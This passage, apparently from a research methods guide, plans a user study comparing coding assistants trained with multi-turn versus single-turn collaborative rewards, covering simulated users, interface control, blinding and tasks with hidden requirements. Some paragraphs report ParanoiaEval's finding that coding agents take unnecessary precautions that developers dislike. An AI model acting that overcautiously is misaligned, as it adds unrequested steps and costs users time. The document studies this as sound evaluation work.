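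Suh and colleagues list the judges, rubric and algorithm as what the single-turn assistant shares with the multi-turn ones. They don't list the amount of training, so a difference in that amount could account for part of a two-point gap.

### CollabLLM's test of looking ahead

Wu and colleagues ran their ablation only on document writing. They compared three rewards for the immediate reply with forward-looking rewards that covered one, two or three further turns. The first immediate reward was a language model's helpfulness score. The second was BLEU, which measures how much of the wording in the finished document matches a target article. The third combined BLEU with the length penalty and the interactivity score, so it is the full reward with a window of zero further turns.

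The forward-looking rewards generally led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity scores. Wu and colleagues chose a window of two turns as a good balance between performance and the amount of computation required.

The six versions in the ablation barely differed in document quality, though. Their BLEU scores ranged from about 0.365 to 0.373, less than one point on the usual 100-point scale, and the target documents came from only 100 articles. In the main document-writing experiment, versions trained with different algorithms ranged from 35.2 to 38.5 on that scale, but some of them had also trained for longer, since the PPO version started from the finished SFT version. The ablation versions differed more clearly in conversation length, from roughly 1,840 to 2,190 tokens.

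Wu and colleagues have released their code for building the data and training the models, so other researchers could repeat the ablation on programming tasks. They would first need to think carefully about the reward. As in the tokenizer example, a wrong guess and a question would both get zero for task success, so their rewards would differ only in the length penalty and interactivity mark, which both tend to favour a short question. A "single-turn" assistant trained this way might learn to ask questions almost as often as the multi-turn one, leaving little difference between them to study.

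Removing the interactivity mark from both rewards would help, but the length penalty would still favour a one-line question over a long failed guess. A helpfulness mark, which Suh and colleagues used for both of their training methods, is closer to how developers usually score single replies. But both assistants would then be trained to score well with a judge that may rate code that looks good above code that works. Whichever reward is used, its components and their weights should be the same in both arms.

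### Four arms and what each comparison answers

A full study would have two trained arms and two untrained ones. Both untrained arms use the base model, but one also has instructions to ask about missing details.

| Comparison | What differs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn trained and single-turn trained | How much of the conversation each reward covers | Does rewarding the outcome of the conversation help programmers? |
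| Multi-turn trained and untrained | The whole training recipe | Is the finished assistant better than the model it started from? |
| Single-turn trained and untrained | Further training on single replies | Does ordinary extra training help or harm? |
| Untrained but prompted to ask, and untrained | The instructions | How much improvement comes from telling the model to ask? |
| Multi-turn trained and untrained but prompted to ask | Training in place of instructions | Is training worth its cost if a paragraph of instructions is free? |

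Earlier studies left out the first comparison, and a study with room for only two arms should choose it. Without an untrained arm, however, this comparison can mislead, because single-turn training may make a model worse at conversation. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that single-turn reinforcement learning produced "effective solvers but poor revisers". When told that an answer was wrong, the trained models tended to repeat it, while a model without this training changed its answer.

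Suppose programmers finish 30 percent of tasks with the untrained assistant, 24 percent with the single-turn one and 30 percent with the multi-turn one. Multi-turn training beats single-turn training by six points, but only because single-turn training made the assistant worse. If the figures were 30, 34 and 40 percent, the gap would still be six points, but both kinds of training would have improved the assistant. A developer would want to know which had happened.

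For the prompted arm, Wu and colleagues have published suitable instructions for the model to ask specific questions when a request lacks detail, offer multiple-choice answers to make replying easier, and avoid repeating information. The other three arms should share one neutral set of instructions in training and in the study.

### Choosing the simulated user

Training with a poor simulated user can make the multi-turn assistant worse than its baseline. In the last row of Suh and colleagues' table, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 4.1 points below the single-turn one. If a user study had tested only that multi-turn assistant, a disappointing result would have provided little evidence about whether rewarding whole conversations helps.

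Using a stronger model to play the user doesn't seem to solve this. Suh and colleagues moved their best role-playing simulator to newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants met 57.5 and 59.2 percent of the WildBench requirements, compared with 57.7 percent before, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters did help, raising the rate from 60.7 to 61.5 to 64.8 percent. A larger role-playing model may write more fluently without behaving more like a real user.

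Role-playing simulators also almost never end a conversation, whereas the fine-tuned simulator usually stopped when the real user had. Programmers leave once the code works or they lose patience, but training only with simulated users who rarely leave gives a coding assistant little incentive to finish quickly.

The obvious choice for a coding study is therefore a simulator fine-tuned on messages that programmers wrote to coding assistants. The existing simulator was trained on general conversations through May 2024, and Suh and colleagues expect it to struggle with long instructions and records of tool use, both common in coding sessions. The simulator also has to keep track of the hidden requirements and answer questions about them correctly. Role-playing models may be better at that because they follow detailed instructions.

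*MIMESIS* (2026) describes training a user simulator in three steps, starting with extra training on the user's side of conversations, then training on explicit reasoning, and finally training for realistic behaviour. When its researchers skipped the first step and began reinforcement learning from an ordinary pretrained model, performance soon deteriorated on many of their 23 tasks. They compared individual runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

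Both assistants should use the same simulated user wherever they need one. In *Reasoning While Asking*, changing the simulated user from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o-mini raised accuracy from 32.7 to 34.0 percent, and the trained model also asked more questions.

### Reply length and formatting

Training changes how replies look as well as what they contain. *CollabSciReM* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model for scientific conversations, compared its own reward with CollabLLM's. The model trained with CollabLLM's reward wrote replies 1.5 to 2.1 times as long, yet on a set of difficult science questions it was no more accurate than the base model. Removing one component of the CollabSciReM reward lengthened replies to those questions to 1,966 tokens and lowered accuracy from 31.65 to 23.06 percent.

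Users notice differences in length and formatting. One participant in the study by Suh and colleagues preferred a reply because it was slightly longer, and another praised its "bolded headlines". A third rejected a reply for its unnecessary titles. The judges' rubric may have encouraged such differences, since a reply needed "thorough and accurate information" to get the top score.

Shorter replies can help programmers, so not every difference in length between the assistants is a confound. But if the multi-turn assistant saves time only because it writes fewer comments and explanations, developers could get the same benefit by asking any assistant to be brief.

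Both assistants should therefore be trained with the same length penalty and the same maximum reply length. Even the same penalty can affect them differently, because CollabLLM's penalty is capped. When the reward includes two further turns, the penalty reaches its cap sooner, which leaves less pressure to be brief. Researchers should give the finished assistants the same requests and count the words of explanation, lines of code, headings and bullet points in each reply. If the difference is large, it is better to adjust the penalty and retrain both assistants than to cut replies short during the study.

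### Checks before recruiting programmers

Simulated tests are much cheaper than sessions with programmers, so it is worth using them first to check that the two assistants have similar basic coding skill and behave differently enough for people to tell them apart.

Researchers can compare the two trained assistants' skill by giving both fully specified programming tasks that neither saw in training and running hidden tests on the code. Their skill may well differ. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that multi-turn training made models worse at solving reasoning problems in one attempt and gave no obvious advantage when they had several. The decline was smaller when the reward fell with each extra turn, which encouraged the model to solve the problem early. Those models received only basic feedback on their answers, so the result may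 not carry over to training with an informative user.

The researchers should decide in advance how far apart the two assistants' pass rates can be, perhaps five percentage points, and show that the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. A nonsignificant result isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large difference. With pass rates near 50 percent, an interval of plus or minus five points requires about 770 tasks per assistant if the results are independent. Giving both assistants the same tasks usually reduces that number.

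If the assistants fail this check, adding fully specified tasks to the training of both may narrow the gap. Any remaining gap could be a real effect of multi-turn training, good or bad, and programmers would experience it in real use. The study could still go ahead, but a difference in finished code would no longer be good evidence of better collaboration.

To check behaviour, researchers can give each assistant vague requests and count how many hidden requirements it discovers, how many of those the final code reflects, and how many questions it asks before writing anything. They should also include clear requests, as CollabLLM did, to see whether either assistant asks needless questions. The paired complete and vague tasks of Raghavendra and colleagues offer a convenient format.

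This check has to cover whole conversations, because assistants that perform similarly in a single turn can differ widely over several. *ClarEval* (2026) scored 11 coding systems on how well they clarified ambiguous requests. Claude Opus 4.1 and Aider with GPT-5 had similar scores in the single-turn test (0.847 and 0.833) but very different scores over several turns (0.754 and 0.376). The reported correlation between the two settings was only 0.32, though that figure is very uncertain with so few systems.

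This check should use a simulated user that neither assistant trained with. The assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with the basic role-playing simulator scored 88.5 with that simulator and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. Scores from different simulators aren't directly comparable, but the score of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator fell much less, from 88.7 to 82.5. A few pilot sessions with real programmers would be a further safeguard.

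If the two assistants ask about the same things, remember the same requirements and produce equally good code from vague requests, recruiting programmers to compare them would waste money. The researchers would do better to rework the simulator or the reward, and to train more than one model with each recipe in case chance hid a difference the first time.

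## Keeping the interface the same and the assistants' identity hidden

A study comparing two coding assistants needs to use the same interface for both and hide which is which. Any setting in the editor panel or terminal can help one assistant more than the other, and programmers may work differently if they know which assistant the researchers built.

### How much the interface matters on its own

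In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) varied the interface but kept the model the same. They gave 18 computer-science students three versions of an AI programming partner, all running the same GPT-4 model with the same system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the conversation) and the same temperature (a setting that controls how random its replies are).

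In the first version, the assistant only responded to requests. In the second, it also offered help and edited code unasked, for example after a student ran the program or pasted in several lines. The third, Codellaborator, added a visible cursor for the assistant and let conversations attach to particular lines of code.

Each student used all three versions on different small Python tasks. On a 7-point scale of disruption, they gave the first version an average of 1.56, the second 4.61 and Codellaborator 3.78. The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant, but both were clearly more disruptive than the first. Students needed an average of 34.5 seconds to take in a response from the first version and less than 20 seconds with either of the others. They saw the first version as more of a tool and the other two as more of a partner. The time to finish a task did not differ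 significantly between versions.

If the assistant with multi-turn collaborative training had the better panel, programmers might call it more collaborative just because of the panel. A tutorial introduced each version before the students used it, so expectations could also have shaped their ratings. Pu and colleagues analysed 857 exchanges as if they were independent, but the exchanges came from only 18 people, so the p-value makes the timing result look more certain than it is.

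### What to hold constant

| Item | What to keep the same | What a difference could do |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | Program, version, extensions and layout | Better autocomplete or familiar shortcuts speed up the work |
| Tools and permissions | Files the assistant can read, commands it can run, approvals it needs | An assistant that can run tests catches more of its own mistakes |
| System prompt | Exact wording, including any advice about questions | An instruction to ask questions can imitate the effect of training |
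| Sampling settings | Temperature and related settings | More randomness makes the code less predictable |
| Reply limit | Maximum length of one reply | A low limit cuts off a long program but not a short question |
| Response delay | Hardware and server load | Programmers lose time and patience while they wait |
| Display of questions | Position, formatting and way of answering | Easy answering helps whichever assistant asks more |
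| Assistant name | Neutral name and icon | A brand, or a word like "collaborative", creates expectations |

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for unnecessary precautions, such as backing up files that version control already protects. It ran the Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code and the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex, as developers do, so a difference between a Claude model and a GPT model could come from the model or from the software around it. A study of two assistants built from one base model can avoid this problem by running both in the same software.

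Luo and colleagues also began every run in a fresh copy of the project, with no conversation or files left over from earlier runs. A user study should do the same, or the second assistant might find code that the first one wrote.

All arms should use the same system prompt, except the untrained arm that is instructed to ask questions. Researchers should publish the exact wording of the prompt for every arm.

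Even with identical settings, an assistant can help some participants more than others. Pu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to reduce randomness, yet some students got quick, error-free code while others got less consistent help with similar requests. A study can average out this variation only over many sessions.

Two assistants of the same size should produce text at about the same speed on the same hardware, but longer replies still take longer to arrive. Researchers should leave this delay in, because it is a real drawback of a wordy assistant. Both assistants should run on the same servers over the same period so that delays from a busy server don't affect one arm more than the other. The study software should log waiting time separately from the time programmers spend reading and typing.

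Besides giving the assistants a neutral name on the panel, researchers should check that the real names don't appear in error messages or commit messages. They should also ask both assistants what model they are. The answers will probably match because the base model is the same, but further training could have changed one assistant's answer.

### When the same interface suits one assistant better

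An interface can be identical in both arms and still favor one assistant. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents Aporia, an editor extension that makes design questions easy to answer. In the paper's example, a programmer is adding access rules to a website for reviewing conference papers, and one of Aporia's questions is whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. The programmer can read arguments for each answer, click yes or no and add a comment. Aporia saves the decision in an editable list and writes tests to check that the code follows it.

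In pilot sessions, too many questions at once overwhelmed people and too few left them waiting, so the researchers settled on showing five at a time. They then compared Aporia with an ordinary planning agent in a study of 14 programmers, who understood the finished code more accurately with Aporia. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clickable answers, because the saved decisions and the tests also differed. But the pilots suggest that the same questions can be welcome or tiring depending on how they appear.

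If both assistants in a training study used an interface like this, the one that asks more questions would benefit more. If they instead had to work through the whole task without pausing, their questions would go unanswered and they would have to guess or stop. An assistant with multi-turn training may have learned to expect answers, so it could do worse than one that always guesses. That result would be useful for products that work this way, but it wouldn't show whether the training helps when a programmer is available to answer.

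The best default is probably the interface closest to the training conversations, a plain chat where either assistant can end a reply with a question and the programmer types an answer. Developers who plan to offer clickable answers can test both assistants in both interfaces. The software should then turn any suitable question into buttons, whichever assistant asked it. Suppose programmers finish 34 percent of tasks with the single-turn assistant and 40 percent with the multi-turn one in plain chat, and 36 and 48 percent with clickable answers. The benefit of multi-turn training would be 6 percentage points in plain chat and 12 with clickable answers. The drawback is that estimating the difference between these two benefits takes far more sessions than estimating one of them.

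### Who can be kept from knowing

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which assistant a programmer used. It can apply to the participants, the experimenter who runs the sessions, the people who grade the code or rate the conversations, and the analyst.

Participants who believe they have the better assistant may persist longer, forgive more mistakes and give higher ratings. Researchers can hide the assistant's label, but participants will still see how it behaves.

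An experimenter who knows which assistant is in use could explain a task more patiently, or step in sooner, when a programmer is struggling with the one the team hopes will win. Software can assign the assistants without showing the experimenter a label. Anyone who watches the screen will still notice which assistant asks questions, so technical support should come from someone who can't see the conversation and follows a written script.

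Medical researchers often find it harder to hide the treatment. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials of a fertility procedure that takes a small sample of the womb lining. The clinicians had to know whether they were performing the real procedure or a sham, so they made both last about the same time and gave every patient the same instructions.

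Interviews after a session carry a similar risk, because an interviewer can encourage praise for one assistant. *Self-management education for adults with poorly controlled epilepsy (SMILE (UK))* describes a plan for a trial in which some patients attend a course. Interviewers will ask patients not to reveal their group, and if an interviewer finds out anyway, a different researcher will do the next interview. This precaution is sensible, but programmers can hardly discuss an assistant without describing it, so they should complete their ratings on a form before any interview begins.

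Graders of the finished code are much easier to blind. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, notes that researchers can blind the people who assess outcomes even when they can't blind participants. Hidden tests score code the same way whichever assistant was used, but someone still has to decide what to do about a faulty test, and should do so without knowing which arm it affects. Human graders should receive only the final code under a random number, without the conversation or any comments that name the assistant.

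Graders may still recognise an assistant's style, but a 2023 trial from the United States suggests that finished work can reveal little about who or what produced it. Cardiologists guessed whether the initial interpretation of a case came from AI or from a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound scans. They did only slightly better than chance. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) reports that they were right 1,130 times, wrong 845 times and unsure 1,520 times.

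People who rate whole conversations see far more of the assistant's behaviour. The human study in *ParanoiaEval* is a good model for hiding everything except that behaviour. Twenty developers each rated 80 runs in which a coding agent had completed its task correctly. There were 800 runs in total, with two ratings each, and an automated judge had found unnecessary precautions in half of them.

Luo and colleagues hid the model's identity and the judge's verdict from the developers and showed them the runs in random order. They converted every run to the same format, with the task, relevant actions, running time, file changes and final response. Runs of the same task went to different developers, which made direct comparison harder. The developers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, said whether they would accept the output as it was, and marked any actions they thought unnecessary. Satisfaction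 averaged 2.58 for runs with unnecessary precautions and 3.85 for the others.

Some of that gap may exist because every record the developers saw included the specific fact that made the precautions unnecessary, which probably made them easier to spot than in ordinary work. The researchers also didn't ask the developers to guess the model, so it's unclear how well its identity was hidden. A study of two training methods could use the same procedure, but the shared record should contain the whole conversation. Anyone who shortens it needs a fixed rule for what to leave out and shouldn't know which assistant produced it.

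The analyst decides which sessions to exclude and how to treat missing data, and could make those choices in a way that favors one arm. The analyst can be completely blinded if the arms are called X and Y until the main analysis is finished. Conversation data should stay in a separate file until then, because the number of questions in the conversations would reveal which arm is which. The epilepsy trial's plan similarly uses a blinded statistician and separate databases for outcomes and course attendance.

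### What to tell programmers

Researchers can make a placebo look and taste like the real medicine, but they can't similarly disguise an assistant whose first reply asks three questions about the task. They could make the single-turn baseline ask pointless questions too, or stop the collaborative one from asking any, but they would then be testing different assistants. The questions, and the time programmers spend answering them, are part of the effect under study. Researchers can still hide which assistant they hope will do better, and why.

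Nutrition researchers have the same difficulty, because people can see what they are eating. *Recommendations for Designing, Conducting, and Reporting Feeding Trials in Nutrition Research* suggests concealing a trial's purpose in its recruitment materials. This may limit the effect of expectations even when participants correctly guess their diet. An advertisement for a coding study could say "We are studying how programmers work with AI assistants" rather than "Help us test an assistant that asks better questions", which would tell programmers what to look for and which answer would please the researchers.

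The instructions during the session should be just as neutral. They should also leave programmers free to ignore a question, which the instructions in Wu and colleagues' study did not. An ethics committee needs to approve any concealment, and the researchers should explain the full purpose afterwards.

It is hard to say how much expectations would change the result. Lensen and colleagues note that medical trials that randomly blinded only some participants found larger treatment effects in the unblinded groups, but that broader comparisons of blinded and unblinded trials are mixed. Coding assistants could be different. Expectations probably affect satisfaction ratings the most. Hidden tests are less affected, though a programmer who trusts an assistant may check its code less carefully, and one who wants it to succeed may work harder.

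Concealment also makes a study less realistic. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* lists this among the drawbacks of blinding, along with extra expense and slower recruitment. Programmers normally know which product they are using and have heard opinions about it. That knowledge can distort a test of whether a training method works, but a company that wants to predict how customers will react to a launch should run a separate study with the name visible.

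### Asking programmers to guess

To test the blinding, researchers can describe the two kinds of training after a programmer's last session and ask which kind produced the assistant in a particular session. The answers should include "don't know". Bang's index then summarises the guesses in each arm:

$$B = \frac{n_{\text{correct}} - n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{correct}} + n_{\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{unsure}}}$$

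Suppose that of 50 programmers who used the multi-turn assistant, 30 guessed correctly, 10 guessed wrongly and 10 were unsure. The index is (30 − 10) / 50 = 0.4, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.18 to 0.62. A value of 0 means equal numbers guessed correctly and wrongly, 1 means everyone guessed correctly, and −1 means everyone guessed wrongly.

Some researchers treat blinding as successful when the index is between −0.2 and 0.2, while others use a looser range of −0.3 to 0.3. The example's index falls outside both ranges, but Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe these limits as ad hoc and recommend paying more attention to the estimate and its interval.

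The index needs to be calculated separately for each arm because a high value in one arm can be misleading. In one re-examined acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, which gives an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who received sham acupuncture also thought it was real, which gives an index of −0.81. Nearly everyone believed they had the real treatment, so belief could hardly explain a difference between the groups. The same could happen if most programmers assume they have the newer kind of assistant.

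When each programmer uses both assistants, a guess about one assistant's identity also determines the guess about the other's, so researchers should count only one guess per programmer, such as the guess about the first session.

Some people who answer "don't know" may have a suspicion but want to seem balanced, a possibility discussed in *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes of Imperfectly Blinded Controlled Clinical Trials*. In a surgical trial reported in *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, Boulind, Avery and colleagues (2011) asked patients who answered "don't know" to guess anyway. Asking the 10 unsure programmers in the example above to guess would leave the index at 0.4 if they split evenly, but raise it to 0.6 if they all guessed correctly.

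### Why a high index may not mean a leak

A programmer can correctly guess which assistant they used because its name appeared in an error message, because it asked a lot of questions, or because the code worked and they assumed the better assistant had written it. Only the error message is a leak of the assistant's identity. The blinding index is the same in all three cases, so researchers should also ask programmers why they made each guess.

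In the fertility trials, Lensen and colleagues asked 278 women to guess which procedure they had received. The index was 0.51 for the real procedure and 0.23 for the sham. Among women who correctly guessed that they'd had the real one and gave a reason, 64 percent mentioned pain. The real procedure did hurt more, with an average pain score of 4.5 out of 10, compared with 1.4 for the sham.

The researchers randomly chose which women would guess whether their procedure was real or a sham soon after having it, and which would guess at the end of the study, when they knew whether they were pregnant. Of the women who guessed at the end, all nine who had become pregnant after the real procedure guessed correctly. But five of the eight who had become pregnant after the sham also guessed that theirs was real, compared with 15 of the 62 who had the sham and did not become pregnant. The trials found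 no evidence that the procedure improved the chance of pregnancy, so these women seem to have guessed that it was real because they were pregnant. Programmers whose code passes its tests could easily guess for the same reason that they had used the collaboratively trained assistant.

Asking programmers to guess after the first few messages avoids this problem because they don't yet know how the task will end. Early guesses aren't necessarily less accurate. Among women who had the real procedure, the index was 0.60 for early guesses and 0.41 for late ones, probably because the most useful clue, pain, came immediately. A question in the assistant's first reply would give programmers a clue just as early.

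Asking programmers early on to guess which kind of training their assistant had reveals what the study is about. The pilot is the safest place to ask, because the question won't influence participants in the main study, and any clues to the assistants' identity can be removed before it starts. In the main study, researchers could ask a small random group early and check whether those programmers then behave differently from the rest.

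Medical researchers still disagree about what such guesses show. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* warns that correct guesses during or after a trial may come from a real treatment effect, so they aren't clear evidence of bias. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects for intervention groups* says it is unresolved whether treatment success leads to correct guesses or the reverse, and that the CONSORT guideline stopped requiring reports on blinding success for this reason.

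It may be more useful to check whether participants' beliefs changed what they did. Lensen and colleagues compared women within each group by their guesses and found no clear difference in how closely they followed the study's rules. In a coding study, researchers could compare programmers who used the same assistant but made different early guesses, and see whether those who thought they had the multi-turn one answered its questions more fully or kept working longer.

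## Choosing and matching the programming tasks

A study can only show which of two assistants collaborates better if its tasks leave the assistant something to find out from the programmer. Most coding exercises state the inputs, outputs and edge cases, so an assistant can pass every test without asking a question, and asking only loses time. A study that used these exercises would mainly compare basic coding skill, which the researchers have already tried to make equal.

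Scores on problems stated in full are also a poor guide to how well models work with a user. Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Talk*, shortened problems from three coding benchmarks to one-sentence summaries and had a simulated user comment on each attempt, for up to five rounds. The ten models often ranked differently than they had on the full problems, and on one benchmark some models moved four places.

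Removing details indiscriminately can also make a task unrealistic. In one of the original problems, the task is to calculate how long an airline passenger waits for lunch while two flight attendants work through the plane. The one-sentence version omits the order in which they serve the seats, which nobody could guess and few people would forget to mention. On the benchmark that contains this problem, models passed an average of 33.5 percent of the tests with the full text, but only 3.4 percent with just the summary and their own self-criticism. Almost any question would help on such a task, so results on it show little about how an assistant would handle the requests programmers really write.

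Real requests to coding agents are short. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, analysed 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent inside JetBrains editors. First messages averaged 30.7 words and later ones 16 to 19. Three public collections of sessions had visibly different mixes of requests, so Slinko and colleagues argue that no single mix is realistic for everyone. Researchers should decide whose work they want to imitate and look at that group's requests before choosing tasks.

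### A worked example: merging customer records

The most controlled way to build a task is to write a complete specification and its tests, then remove chosen facts from the opening request. This way, the researchers know what is missing and what the right answer is.

Suppose a garden-supply company has separate customer lists for its shop and website, and many people are on both. Each record contains a customer number, name, email address, postcode, phone number, marketing consent and date of last order. The opening request is: "Write merge_customers(shop, web). It gets two lists of customer records, one from our shop and one from our website, and should return a single list with each customer in it once." The request is 31 words long, about the same as the average first message in the JetBrains sessions.

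A starter file sets the names of the function and the fields, because the tests can't call a function if the assistant invented its name. The complete specification also has five rules that are not in the request.

| Hidden requirement | A likely guess | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Two records are the same customer only if both email and postcode match | Match by email alone | Two records share a name and email but not a postcode. The result must contain both. |
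| If the phone numbers differ, keep the shop's | Keep the number from the more recent order | The website record has the more recent order and a different number. The result must have the shop's number. |
| Keep the lower customer number | Keep the shop's customer number | The shop's number is 940 and the website's is 77. The result must have 77. |
| Record consent only if both lists do | Keep the answer from the more recent order | One list has "yes" and the other "no", tried both ways round, with "yes" always more recent. The result must be "no" both times. |
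| Leave out customers who last ordered before 2021 | Keep everyone | One customer last ordered on 31 December 2020 and another on 1 January 2021. Only the second may remain. |

In the tests for phone number, customer number and consent, the two records have the same name, email and postcode, so any sensible matching rule will merge them. If these details differed, an assistant that got the matching rule wrong would fail those tests too, and one missing fact would count several times.

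*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful checklist for choosing what to remove. Annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks and rejected any gap that failed one of seven criteria. The criteria included that a gap had to be plausible in practice, that it had to have a single right answer found nowhere in the project, and that resolving it could not give away another gap.

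Some gaps should become visible only once work begins. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the data, but 11 percent when it had only the written request. The starter project for the customer task could therefore include sample records in which two relatives share an email address. An assistant that looks at the data can notice the problem, but it still has to ask how to handle it.

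Trinh and colleagues accept a task only if models that can't ask for help pass it at most 5 percent of the time. That may be too strict for a study of programmers. Real requests also leave out things that a sensible default would cover, and if no gap can be guessed, an assistant that guesses can never do better than one that asks. *LHAW* (2026) describes how to score each removable fact for how critical it is and how easy it is to guess, which would let researchers choose what mix of facts to remove and publish that mix.

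The mixture strongly affects how often an assistant can get every customer rule right without asking anything. If it has a one-in-three chance of guessing each of the five rules, and the guesses are independent, it will get all five right about 0.4 percent of the time. This rises to about 33 percent if the chance is 80 percent for each rule.

### Making sure each test checks one missing fact

To check a test, researchers can write two versions of the program that differ only in the rule being tested and see whether one passes and the other fails. For the phone rule, one version keeps the shop's number and the other keeps the number from the more recent order. If the shop's record is also the more recent one, both versions return the same number and the test cannot distinguish them.

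*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) reports an experiment with this method on 40 unstated decisions, using two language models. Each model found an input that separated the two versions for 37 of them. Further checks showed that 34 of one model's inputs and 36 of the other's reflected the intended decision rather than an unrelated difference. The method mostly works, but a person still needs to check each input.

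A second check uses versions of a correct program that each break exactly one rule. *SpecPath* (2026) requires each version to fail the test for the rule it breaks. The customer task needs five such versions, and each should also pass the other four tests, since the rules are meant to be separate.

Tests can also contain unintended hidden requirements. If the phone test compared the whole merged record, it would also check which order date the function kept, although no rule covers that. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a widely used benchmark, found 141 tasks whose tests relied on unstated behaviour, names or files. The engineers repaired 119 of these tasks and discarded 22. This mistake is worse in a user study, because an assistant could ask the right question and the programmer would have no answer.

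*E2E-SWE* (2026) addresses this by comparing the specification and the tests one assertion at a time. Where a test depends on a choice the specification leaves open, the researchers either state the choice or accept any reasonable answer. In the customer task, the tests would accept either order date.

Some requirements are obvious enough that researchers need neither state them nor deliberately hide them. For example, two empty lists should produce an empty list, and a programmer would be annoyed to be asked about it. *TestJack* (2026) separates requirements that readers can be expected to infer from ambiguous ones, and counts an unstated requirement as ambiguous if most models skip it. Researchers could run several models on the opening request alone and count how many skip each requirement. Models sometimes skip a clear requirement, so a person should make the final decision.

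### Removing information from real bug reports

Two related studies built underspecified tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects. Each issue comes with tests to check solutions, and human annotators had already judged it complete enough to solve.

The earlier paper, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4o to shorten every issue, keeping the technical terms but removing much of the detail. It ran each model with the full issue, with the short issue alone, and with the short issue plus a simulated user. The simulated user answered only from the full issue, and replied that it didn't have the information when the answer wasn't there. It could also tell the model which files needed changing.

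Every model did significantly better with the simulated user than with the short issue alone, and significantly worse than with the full issue. With the simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its full-issue success rate, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent of its own. The instructions in this experiment required the models to ask questions, so the results show how much the answers helped but not whether a model would have asked without being told to.

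The short issues also differed from naturally vague ones, which contained more code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the problem. People tend to leave out some kinds of information but include others. The later study, *Asking What Matters* by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), therefore removed information by category.

The researchers started from 112 issues that SWE-bench's annotators had marked as badly underspecified and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then identified which categories each of the 500 complete issues contained and wrote three versions of each issue with different categories removed. The researchers checked 50 of the 1,500 rewrites by hand. They ran a coding agent that could not ask questions on 700 versions that each lacked one to three categories. It solved 23.7 percent of them, compared with 43.8 percent when it had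 the full issues.

To estimate which categories mattered most, they trained statistical models to predict success from the categories an issue still contained. They then calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each category contributes to the predictions. The last column shows each category's share of the total.

| Category | Example of missing information | Share of estimated importance (%) |
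|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message, or where the program crashes | 34.0 |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change, and how | 18.4 |
| Version and environment | The Python version that shows the fault | 16.3 |
| Reproduction steps | The command or input that triggers it | 14.3 |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value or output format | 10.5 |
| External references | The content of a linked document | 6.5 |

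Error information comes first, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a trend rather than a firm ranking. The prediction models may also have been weaker than they look. The paper reports accuracy above 80 percent, against 52 percent for always predicting the more common outcome. But if only 23.7 percent of the runs succeeded, always predicting failure would have been right about 76 percent of the time.

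The ranking also comes from bug reports, where an error message can lead an agent straight to the faulty file. The customer task has no error message, and all five of its hidden requirements are expected behaviour, which ranked fifth. That low rank is not a reason for a study of new features to avoid hiding expected behaviour.

The fall in success is more useful for planning because it shows that removing a few kinds of information can roughly halve success without making the tasks impossible. Much of the loss was also recoverable. On 250 of the issues, the agent solved 22.4 percent without the removed information, 35.6 percent after a simulated user answered GPT-5's questions, and 41.6 percent with the full text.

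One published example shows the risk of having a model rewrite the task requests. An issue from the astronomy library Astropy proposed changing how the library stores certain arrays in tables, after first warning users. GPT-5 was supposed to remove the version information, external references and expected behaviour, but keep implementation details. It removed the proposed warning, even though this also counted as an implementation detail. It also called a table a "tabular container" and ended the rewrite with three questions for the reader, including one about how much notice users should get. A user study needs far fewer tasks than a benchmark, so researchers can write the requests themselves.

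### Telling programmers what they want

A simulated user can have the complete specification and follow an instruction not to repeat it. Pan and colleagues limited the length of some of the simulated user's messages to help prevent such repetition. A human programmer who has the specification on screen will probably paste it into the first message, which is sensible but makes the task fully specified again.

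*Reading Between the Lines* (2022) and *CoLadder* (2023) displayed their tasks as images so that participants would write their own requests. Participants can't copy and paste text from an image, but they can still retype all five customer rules, and many current assistants can read a screenshot. It is better to present the goal in a form that doesn't work as a ready-made prompt.

| Way of conveying intent | What programmers get in the customer task | Cost in control | Cost in realism |
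|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A finished version that merges records they enter, with its code hidden | They may infer the wrong rule or miss one | They rarely have a working copy of what they are about to build |
| Role with background knowledge | A page about the company and its customers | They may draw different conclusions from it | They have to imagine a job they learned about minutes earlier |
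| Private notes | The five rules in a panel that blocks copying | Low, unless they type in all the rules at once | High, because they pass on rules they have no reason to care about |
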